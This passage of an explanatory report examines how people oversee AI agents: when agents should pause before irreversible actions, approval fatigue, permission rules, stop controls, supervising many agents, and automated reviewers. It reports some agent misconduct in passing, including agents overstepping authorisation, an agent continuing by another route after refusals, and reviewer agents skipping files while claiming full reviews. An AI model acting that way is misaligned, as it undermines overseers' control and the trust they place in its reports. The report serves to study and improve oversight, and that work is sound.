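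The next irreversible step needs its own field because an agent can carry it out in seconds, as happened at PocketOS. The field is useful only if the scientist sees it in time, which depends on when the agent stops to ask. The field follows Pista's example and describes one operation instead of listing 14 files. Grouping can hide the one unusual file, so the display also has to show exceptions.

The outside evidence shows this exception. The display includes it because people who compared sources did best in Wu and colleagues' study, and because the participant who believed the trace of the pizza order had no separate count of the items in the cart. *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests screenshots or short video replays for the same purpose. For files, comparing them directly is better, since a screenshot of two identical names would only reinforce the mistake. The display should show the mismatch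 first, so the scientist doesn't have to find it in the last of seven fields.

The full display could still fail, because seven fields may be too many to read and six unremarkable entries could make the scientist more confident without making the seventh more noticeable. A fair test would give people both sound and faulty runs, including some in which the agent's own entries are wrong, and compare the full display with the standard trace and with the outside evidence alone. It would have to count the errors people catch and the good work they reject, and record their confidence in each case.

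It would also have to be larger than most studies so far. Suppose the standard trace lets people catch 54% of errors, as in Microsoft's final study, and the new display raises this to 75%. Researchers would need about 80 independent judgements of faulty runs for each display, compared with 24 in Microsoft's study, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement.

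## When an agent should stop and ask

A warning about the next irreversible step helps only if the agent waits for someone to read it. Without that pause, an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. But an agent that waits before every step saves its user very little work, so designers need a way to decide which actions justify an interruption.

### The asking rule

Decision theory gives a simple answer. An agent should ask before an action when

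p × L × c > k

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss avoided by stopping it, c is the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and k is the loss from the interruption. The designer uses this calculation to decide when the agent should request a check, just as a supervisor would use it to decide whether a check is worth making.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, for an expected loss of $20, and interrupting someone to ask costs $1.50 (a minute and a half at $60 an hour). The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent should ask at the 17% catch rate, where asking prevents an average loss of $3.40, but not at 5%, where it prevents only $1.00, even though the action is just as dangerous. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 7.5%.

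But the $20 expected loss remains, and an automated check that, like Anthropic's, stopped 89% of such errors would prevent $17.80 of it.

The idea goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

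Horvitz derived a threshold for acting from four outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. If acting gains a when the user wants it and costs b when the user doesn't, the program should act without asking only if the probability that the user wants it exceeds

p* = b / (a + b)

If opening a calendar correctly saves four seconds and opening an unwanted one wastes one second, p* is 1/5, so the program can act on a guess. If a correct deletion saves a minute and a wrong one wastes 40 hours, p* is about 99.96%. This threshold compares only acting with not acting. Asking makes sense when the program is too uncertain to act but the user's answer would be worth more than the bother of being asked, which Horvitz also wanted designers to count.

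LookOut did not need a catch rate, because users know whether they want an appointment. Someone approving a shell command, however, may not know whether it is safe. Adding the catch rate c to the rule accounts for this, and suggests that agents should prefer asking what the user wants over asking whether a command is dangerous. "Did you mean the shared copies too?" is easier to answer correctly than a request to allow a line of code.

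The rule also needs a value for p, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. An agent that has misread a request is often confident that it understood it, and in the authorisation tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that asked the user often did so only after they had overstepped. It is safer to set p for each type of action from records of how often similar actions went wrong, and to require the agent to ask first for the most damaging types, whatever its own estimate.

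Wrong refusals also reduce the value of asking. If the person in the example refused 3% of the correct actions, and each refusal took $10 of work to fix, asking would be worth about $0.30 less. That hardly matters when the possible loss is $2,000, but it could determine whether asking is worthwhile when the loss is small.

### Too many requests

Each request can also lower the catch rate for later ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 carry the risk in the example and 90 are harmless. If it asks only about the risky ones, the catch rate stays at 17%, and the requests prevent 10 × $3.40 = $34 of expected loss for $15 of interruptions. If it asks about all 100, half of the risky actions come after the fiftieth request, when the catch rate is 5%. The requests then prevent only $22 of expected loss and cost $150. This assumes that the requests themselves caused the fall from 17%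 to 5%, which Anthropic's experiment suggests but doesn't prove.

People also turn off prompts that annoy them, and then lose the protection those prompts gave. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

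An automated filter can make requests rarer and more informative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the company's check. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person reviews only what the check blocks. Out of 10,000 actions, the person would see about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. About 17% of requests would then concern a real danger, compared with 0.1% if the person reviewed every action. If a dangerous action causes a $2,000 loss and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions they see, the value of each request rises from $0.34, well below the cost of interrupting, to about $58.

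The sample of 52 actions is small and the one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the gain is so large that moderate errors in either would not reverse it. In practice, when Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer route and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The check's mistakes also show where a question would help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and could clarify this in a few seconds if asked.

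### Standing rules that only postpone the decision

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including answering email and booking an airport ride. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

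One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer sent them, including all seven that went too far. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
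|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 were permitted by an "allow" rule.

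It is unclear why participants in this group approved so many requests. Those who objected most strongly could choose "never" and would then see no more requests of that kind, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer excessive actions in total. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, and the difference from the automated-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

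The results also limit the argument about too many requests, because people who saw 10 requests did not block more than those who saw 18. Fewer requests therefore don't automatically mean closer attention, at least in an 11-minute session that leaves little time for fatigue. Yan's blocking rate also doesn't exactly measure how often people caught problems. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many were probably glad of it.

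### What an approval or a refusal means

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier article. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the actions were acceptable.

The difference between 97% and 39% is also partly due to a plan containing many steps, since a user who dislikes one may reject the whole plan. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. A user who paid the same attention to each step, whether reviewing it alone or in a plan, could therefore produce both figures. Real plans vary in length, and objections to their steps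 are seldom independent.

Still, people evidently read the plans, and the timing may help. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, when they still have the goal in mind. A request about a single command interrupts them while they are doing something else, and it is less clear what the command is for. Anthropic did not test which of these differences matters most.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle requests from coding agents. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some looked only for one detail, such as the file name.

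Most participants said they paid more attention to riskier requests. 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read things than change them. But a third had become less careful over time, and time pressure also made people less careful. One interviewee at first worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

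These habits are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views on permissions. The reports suggest more careful review than the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment do, but the two are compatible, because someone may intend to examine every deletion and still miss one that appears after forty harmless commands.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A program that learns from past clicks might stop asking about deletions because a tired user kept approving them. They also found that people judge a deletion partly by whether they can undo it, so they suggest that requests state how to recover from the action, where possible.

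Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. "Don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password" are different instructions, but a button marked "deny" covers both. Salerno and colleagues want interfaces to let users specify which they mean. This would take an extra moment, which seems reasonable given that people refuse in only 3% of cases.

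### Choosing checkpoints in a long task

The asking rule treats each action separately, but in a long task, an early error can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, CHI 2026) calculates when a person should check the agent's work so that such a task is finished correctly in the least time.

In an initial observational study, eight people used three commercial and open-source agents. They tended to check whether the result looked right, go back through the steps to find what had gone wrong, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

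The model assigns a time to each part of this cycle. If the person has verified everything up to step i and will check next at step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

V(j) is the expected time from a verified step j to the end, if the person checks at the best points from then on. The second term covers the case where every action since i was right. The sum covers each place where the first error might be. In each case, the person inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, the agent repeats everything from m to j, and the work continues from the last correct step. A program calculates these times backwards from the end of the task and picks the j that makes T smallest.

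More checks save time when errors are common, tasks are long or redoing the work is slow. For example, suppose a task has two steps, and confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 5, explaining a correction 15, and redoing a step 20. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single check at the end takes 24 seconds on average, compared with 31 for a check after each step. If the agent gets each step right only 60% of the time, checking after each step is faster, at 87 seconds compared with 92.

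Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

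Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. By then the person had already spent time confirming correct work, and there was little left to redo.

The agents in this study were unreliable by current standards. The researchers chose success rates that gave an agent about a one-in-three chance of completing a task without an error, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. A more reliable agent's best schedule would have fewer checks. The study also compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so it can't show that the calculated points were better than, for example, a check halfway through.

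The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right, which is a more serious limitation for silent errors. Once a person has approved a step, the model treats everything before it as correct. But in the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A person who misses an error loses the time spent checking and has less reason to look at those steps again.

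The model also measures every loss in time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrongly sent email or a permanent deletion does more harm than losing the seconds needed to redo a step, and they suggest mandatory checks before such actions. Their schedule could then determine any further checks on steps that can be undone.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not help people as much with correcting such actions once they became visible.

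This is plausible, since reviewing a plan does not make the person more alert twenty minutes later. In interviews, people's decisions to step in depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, as well as on which controls they had.

Preventing errors can still be more effective than catching more of them. Suppose an agent would make 100 errors and its supervisor catches 20% of them, leaving 80. Doubling the catch rate would leave 60, while a plan review that prevented half of the errors would leave 40, even if the supervisor still caught only 20% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical, and the errors that remain after a plan review may well be harder to catch, since the review will have removed the obvious misunderstandings.

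### When people step in

Some designers prefer to predict when a person will want to step in, rather than calculate when the person should. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with an agent in their browser. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. The researchers grouped the people by how often and when they intervened, how much they did themselves, and whether they gave control back.

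| Style | How often and when | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent usually worked to the end |
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late | The person tended to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person returned control to the agent |

The researchers set the number of styles by telling the grouping program to find four. Because the study had only 20 people, the groups are best seen as a description of how much users differ. The same schedule of requests would probably annoy a hands-off user and come too late for a collaborative one.

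People stepped in to correct errors, to free an agent stuck in a loop, and to handle awkward page elements such as drop-down menus. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they hadn't stated. Some asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and only realised they cared about the brand when they saw what it was choosing. Asking them at the start might not have helped, since people can't always list their preferences until they see an example that violates one.

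Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention. A better measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of interventions that a model predicts with the share of its predicted interventions that actually happen. Never predicting an intervention scores 0, and predicting one at every step, which would mean asking all the time, scores 0.26. The model scored 0.30, a small gain over asking all the time.

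The researchers nevertheless built the predictions into an agent, and 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original. Only four of them had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign versions at random, so differences in the people or their expectations could explain part of the improvement. People may also prefer an agent that asks less often, even when its timing is poor.

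A deeper problem with learning from interventions is that supervisors often fail to step in when they should, and the records only show when they did. A model trained on someone who never noticed a wrong deletion would learn that the agent doesn't need to ask before deleting. This method could be useful for learning minor preferences, such as which toothpaste to buy, but for dangerous actions the training data would have to include errors that the user missed.

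### When agents recover unaided

An agent may also correct an error before anyone has time to help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% for errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% for those in web tasks.

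In one web task, the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the box for the departure airport. It typed "SEA" there in the next step, recognised the mistake one step later, and reopened the airline's website three steps after that. When the record showed that an agent noticed its error, it usually did so about one step after making it, as in this case. Recovery times varied more. The median was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest recovery took 78 steps.

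A supervisor who sees a harmless error in a desktop task could reasonably give the agent two or three steps to fix it before stepping in. Half of the desktop recoveries happened within two steps, so the agent had fixed at least 27% of all desktop errors by then. It would eventually fix at most about 38% of the errors that remained, so the odds of an unaided recovery are lower after that point.

The asking rule can account for this by counting only errors that the agent would not fix itself. If 54.8% of errors in the $2,000 example resolved themselves before causing a loss, asking at a 17% catch rate would be worth about $1.54 instead of $3.40, hardly more than the interruption costs. The same discount would be a mistake for an irreversible action, because an agent that deletes the wrong file can't restore it by noticing the error one step later.

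In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. Both models are now old, so current agents may recover more often. Even then, recovering from only some errors may not be enough. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some, about the same as when they recovered from none.

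Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent did not fix, depending on the model. But it started from errors the researchers had already found, whereas a supervisor has to notice them first. The study also included no interventions, so it is unknown whether stepping in at the predicted moments would have improved the results.

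### Stopping at once and being able to undo

Asking at the right time doesn't help if the person's answer has no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of approval steps that record a click but let the action go ahead whatever the answer. It recommends following a real action from request to effect to confirm that a refusal prevents it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise lists the ability to stop the action among its requirements for oversight during a run, along with an independent basis for judgement. It adds that interruptions help only when they prompt people to think rather than click out of habit.

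A stop control has to work at once because damage accumulates while the person reacts. Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second. If the user takes 10 seconds to notice and 20 to find the right control, and the command takes another 5 to work, the agent will delete 175 emails. Finding the control causes most of that delay and is the easiest part to shorten. In 1999, Horvitz listed an efficient way to end an automated service among the principles for such software. An agent should therefore obey any plain request to stop, from whatever device the user is on, as the incident with Summer Yue's inbox showed.

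The stop control should also act outside the language model. If "stop" is just another message for the agent to interpret, the agent may take several more actions before it receives the message, or may misread it. Software that cuts off the agent's access to its tools does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The software also has to cancel queued commands and stop any scripts or helper agents that the agent started, since these can continue after the agent has stopped.

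Stopping an agent can do harm when it leaves work half finished. An agent interrupted while moving files may have removed some from the old folder without updating the scripts that need them. A pause is therefore often a better first response, because it prevents further actions and keeps the state of the task, so the person can decide whether to continue, take over or undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends interruption, pause and takeover to keep events from moving faster than people can correct them. It also recommends step-by-step confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

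Reversible actions give people more time to correct a mistake. They also reduce the loss, L, in the asking rule. If a backup cuts the loss in the example from $2,000 to $20, asking at a 17% catch rate is worth about three cents, and the agent should proceed. Claude Code's automated mode applies this logic to edits within a project folder. It makes them without a check because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.

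In the project folder, the agent could move the 14 supposed duplicates to a holding folder and carry on. It would then need to ask only once, before permanently deleting them, instead of stopping 14 times. It should ask after the scientist and the colleague have had a chance to use the tidied folder, since the colleague is the one most likely to notice the missing corrections. If the holding folder empties automatically after 30 days and the colleague doesn't return to the data until the sixth week, the corrections will already be gone.

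## One person supervising many agents

When an agent seldom stops to ask questions, its supervisor is free to start a second one, and perhaps a third. Each agent still needs some attention, which limits how many one person can supervise.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers worked on this limit in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person then has to spend on it:

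fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

The 1 stands for the robot that the person is dealing with while the others run.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, reviews took an average of 5.8 minutes when people missed a silent error and 10.8 minutes when they caught it. Suppose an AI agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs a review. The fan-out is 20 / 5.8 + 1, or about 4.4 agents, with the shorter review time and about 2.9 with the longer one. This rough example shows the danger of treating fan-out as a target, because a supervisor can raise it by reviewing less carefully.

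Both figures are also upper limits, since reaching them requires the person to be busy every minute and the agents to finish neatly one after another. If the times vary at random, as in a standard queueing model, a person with four agents and 5.8-minute reviews is busy about 75% of the time. Each agent still waits more than five minutes on average before its review begins.

Interaction effort tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into an instruction. They think understanding the robot's situation, which the person has to do again at every switch, probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If switching between agents lengthens a 5.8-minute review to 8 minutes, fan-out falls from 4.4 to 3.5.

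Most of the interaction effort is mental, so it is hard to time directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can use, counting how many are working on average (the fan-out), and solving the formula for the effort. If three agents are working on average and each can run alone for 20 minutes, the effort is 20 / (3 − 1), or 10 minutes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also calculate interaction effort from measured fan-out.

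### Agents that seem to be doing well

The formula is useful only if the person knows when an agent needs attention. This is easy to tell when a robot stops in front of a rock, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be approaching its target quickly and still be heading into a dead end. Their users often saw the dead end before the robot detected it, and stepped in. Someone supervising four agents will usually be looking at a different one when this happens, and may miss the problem.

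In software, the delay between an error and its first visible sign can take up most of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the main group of runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after another 67% of the run. In a 20-minute run, that would mean an error at about four minutes and no symptom for the next 13. If the agent works acceptably for only four minutes, the fan-out with 5.8-minute reviews is 1.7, but the supervisor would reasonably believe it is 4.4.

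Removing approval prompts can create the same false impression. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions now that an automated check has replaced most prompts. If an agent used to work for two minutes and then need one minute of attention, a ninefold increase in working time would raise the fan-out from 3 to 19. But an agent that asks less often doesn't necessarily do correct work for nine times as long.

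One of the customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in "when I need to". If a session made a silent error, he would have no way of knowing that he needed to check in.

### Two agents at once

Supervising more agents may also make a person less aware of what each one is doing. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 12 students supervise two kinds of simulated agent. One recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions, and the other kept a ship on its planned path. The students supervised one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks.

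When the students supervised two agents at once instead of one, their average workload score rose from 39.8 to 48.3, and their situation awareness score fell by a third, from 25.0 to 16.6. They also felt less able to keep track of what the agents were doing. Situation awareness was lower when the two agents were of different kinds (15.1) than when they were of the same kind (18.2). When students supervised one agent at a time, the kind of agent made no significant difference to awareness. A developer may therefore find it easier to supervise three coding agents than one agent each for code, email and data analysis.

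The students rated their own awareness, and Xu and colleagues did not report the students' accuracy in this experiment. The results therefore don't show how many more errors people miss when they supervise two agents, and are even less informative about ten.

In a second experiment, with 22 students, displays that included the agents' reasoning raised accuracy from about 75% to 82% and reduced workload. Xu and colleagues did not report separately how many errors the students caught.

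### Agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff probably run more agents per person than almost anyone else. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Most organisations are not in this position. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

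*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This "meta-work" includes monitoring agents' output and building tools to see what they are doing. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the share in the infrastructure group as 29%. The 10%, 22% and 29% figures are shares of sessions rather than working hours, so they don't show how much of the day people spend managing agents.

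Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, also estimates how long it would take to read everything the agents write in a week. At 250 words a minute, it would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 9% of the output. Someone would have to choose which parts to read, though much of the output may not be worth reading.

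None of these figures measures how many errors the staff catch. Hochstein also observes that the company never discusses in its report whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For oversight, a waiting agent is fairly harmless because it can't delete anything. The greater risk is that people will shorten their reviews to keep the agents working.

### Choosing what to look at

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that someone with hundreds of agents can't supervise each in detail and has to decide which ones deserve scrutiny. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of choosing. The system can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but doesn't prioritize a robot in trouble. A security guard whose screen cycles through the cameras may miss a quick intruder for the same reason. The person can instead choose from a summary of all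 the robots, which leads to better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or the system can calculate which robot most needs attention.

A calculated ranking can direct the supervisor's attention to the wrong agent if it measures need poorly. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will always come first, although the best decision may be to abandon it. Similarly, if a guard's screen shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will show trees moving in the wind on a windy night.

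Agents' requests for help are a poor measure of how much they need attention. An engineer at Anthropic compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. A better ranking starts with the rule for when an agent should ask, which multiplies the chance of an error by the loss it would cause and by the catch rate. Dividing the result by the review time shows where a minute of attention prevents the most loss. This table uses invented figures and a catch rate of 50%.

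| Waiting item | Chance of error | Loss | Review time | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | 5% | $20 | 1 minute | $0.50 |
| Code change on a test copy | 20% | $100 | 10 minutes | $1.00 |
| Permanent deletion | 1% | $2,000 | 2 minutes | $5.00 |

The deletion comes first even though it is the least likely to be wrong. If a backup reduced the loss to $20, the saving would fall to five cents a minute and the deletion would come last. Reversibility can therefore matter more than the chance of an error.

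The customers in Vorwerck's account already rank their work informally. The engineer at Nuro personally checks code reviews before they go to other teams. An engineer at Gusto verifies every step when an agent works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the automated check approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

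Reporting by exception saves more attention, because the supervisor sees only the unexpected. Before Anthropic released its automated check, the Nuro engineer built a tool that approved about 90% of actions, the routine ones, and sent him the sensitive ones. This works for exceptions that software can recognise, such as a failed test or a payment above a limit, but a silent error produces no exception, so the supervisor gets no report of it.

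Rankings and exception rules can also preserve their own mistakes. If nobody notices the errors in one kind of work, its recorded error rate stays low and it gets even less review. Random sampling avoids this because every output is equally likely to be checked, however safe it looks.

Sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate but a poor way to catch individual errors. A supervisor who reviews 300 random outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, provided they would notice every error. If they would notice only 39% of errors, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, that limit rises to about 2.6%.

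### Review for a reliability target

An organisation may want to know how much human review it needs for a given share of final results to be right. If people review a share s of the cases, then

reliability = s × h + (1 − s) × a

where h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right and a is the share of unreviewed cases that are right.

Suppose an organisation wants 76% of cases decided correctly, people get 90% of the cases they review right, and the agent alone is right 60% of the time. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the organisation can only choose cases for review at random, and people have to review 53% of them. Suppose another agent is also right 60% of the time overall, but is less confident when it is wrong. If people review the 30% of cases it is least confident about, and it gets 70% of the rest right, the organisation meets the same target.

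Tests of real systems found a similar effect. *READY or Not* (Wang et al., 2026) compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. At ten minutes a review, the first system would take 16 more hours of human time per 1,000 cases, a difference that could not be predicted from the accuracy figures alone.

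These results depend heavily on the reviewers' success rate, which *READY or Not* assumes rather than measures. When the assumed rate falls from 90% to 80%, the average amount of review rises by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no system that still handles some cases alone exceeds 77.5% reliability, and 311 of the 496 policies tested send every case to a person.

Even 80% may be optimistic for silent errors. If an agent is right 60% of the time, and its reviewers accept all its right answers but fix only 39% of the wrong ones, reviewing every case would raise accuracy to 75.6%, just short of the 76% target.

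An organisation also needs experts to check an agent's work before it can trust the agent to work unreviewed. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that the number of checks needed depends on how far the agent's error rate is below the permitted rate. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, about 100 checked answers give an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the agent is within the limit. If the true rate is 9%, it takes about 2,400. When there isn't enough evidence to approve any way of automating the work, the paper's method sends the tasks to human experts.

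### Automated reviewers

The obvious way to help one person supervise more agents is to have another AI system read the agents' work first. An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated check's catch rate stayed flat over a session while the testers' fell. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that human review capacity does not grow when agents produce more code. It recommends using automated monitoring to direct people to the cases that need judgement, with a named person making the final decision.

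The saving depends on how many outputs the automated reviewer can pass. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses a quick screen that either passes an agent's output or sends it on for a fuller review, in that case by a language model. If a share π of outputs contain errors, and the screen flags a share r of the faulty ones and f of the good ones, the fuller review has to cover

π × r + (1 − π) × f

of all outputs. Suppose a person does the fuller review, and 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A screen that flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the good ones sends on 40 and 95, or 135 in total. The table assumes that the person takes eight minutes per output and catches 39% of the errors they see.

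| What the person reads | Outputs | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 133 | About 20 |
| A random sample | 135 | 18 | About 3 |
| What the screen flags | 135 | 18 | About 16 |

The screen makes the person about six times as effective in the same 18 hours. Using it still catches fewer errors than reading everything, because the screen has to flag an error and the person then has to notice it. The person would have to catch 49% of the flagged errors to match reading everything. That may be realistic, since 30% of the flagged outputs are wrong and people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

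An automated reviewer could also send faulty work back to the agent without waiting for a person. However, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* found, in a test on 1,676 difficult questions, that errors could survive repeated revisions even when the AI verifier eventually became highly confident in the answer. People therefore have reason to be somewhat suspicious of a confident verdict that follows many revisions.

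A more serious objection is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent's own check and a second reviewer each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 80%, even though two approvals look more convincing than one. Using a different model may help, but giving the reviewer different information probably matters more. In the project folder, a reviewer that read only the trace would see "duplicate removed" and agree, while one that opened both spreadsheets could find the 12 values that differ.

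In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the record of 72% of the failed runs contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent AI reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of runs, compared with 33% for human review.

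These percentages are estimates of what might have helped, because the researchers did not rerun the agents with a reviewer. Claude, an AI model, made the judgements, and no person has yet checked a sample of them. Every run had failed, so the study can't show how often such a reviewer would reject good work.

Automated reviewers may also check less than they report. Wang and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The supervisor should therefore use the command record to see which files a reviewer opened, and plant plausible errors to find out what it misses.

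A person may never see the errors that an automated reviewer passes. In the example, the screen passes 865 outputs, 10 of them wrong. If the supervisor checks a random 50 of the 865 in every batch, they will find an error in the passed work about once every four or five batches. These checks prevent very little harm directly, but they give the supervisor a chance to discover a kind of error that the reviewer consistently misses.

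## What organisations and the law must provide

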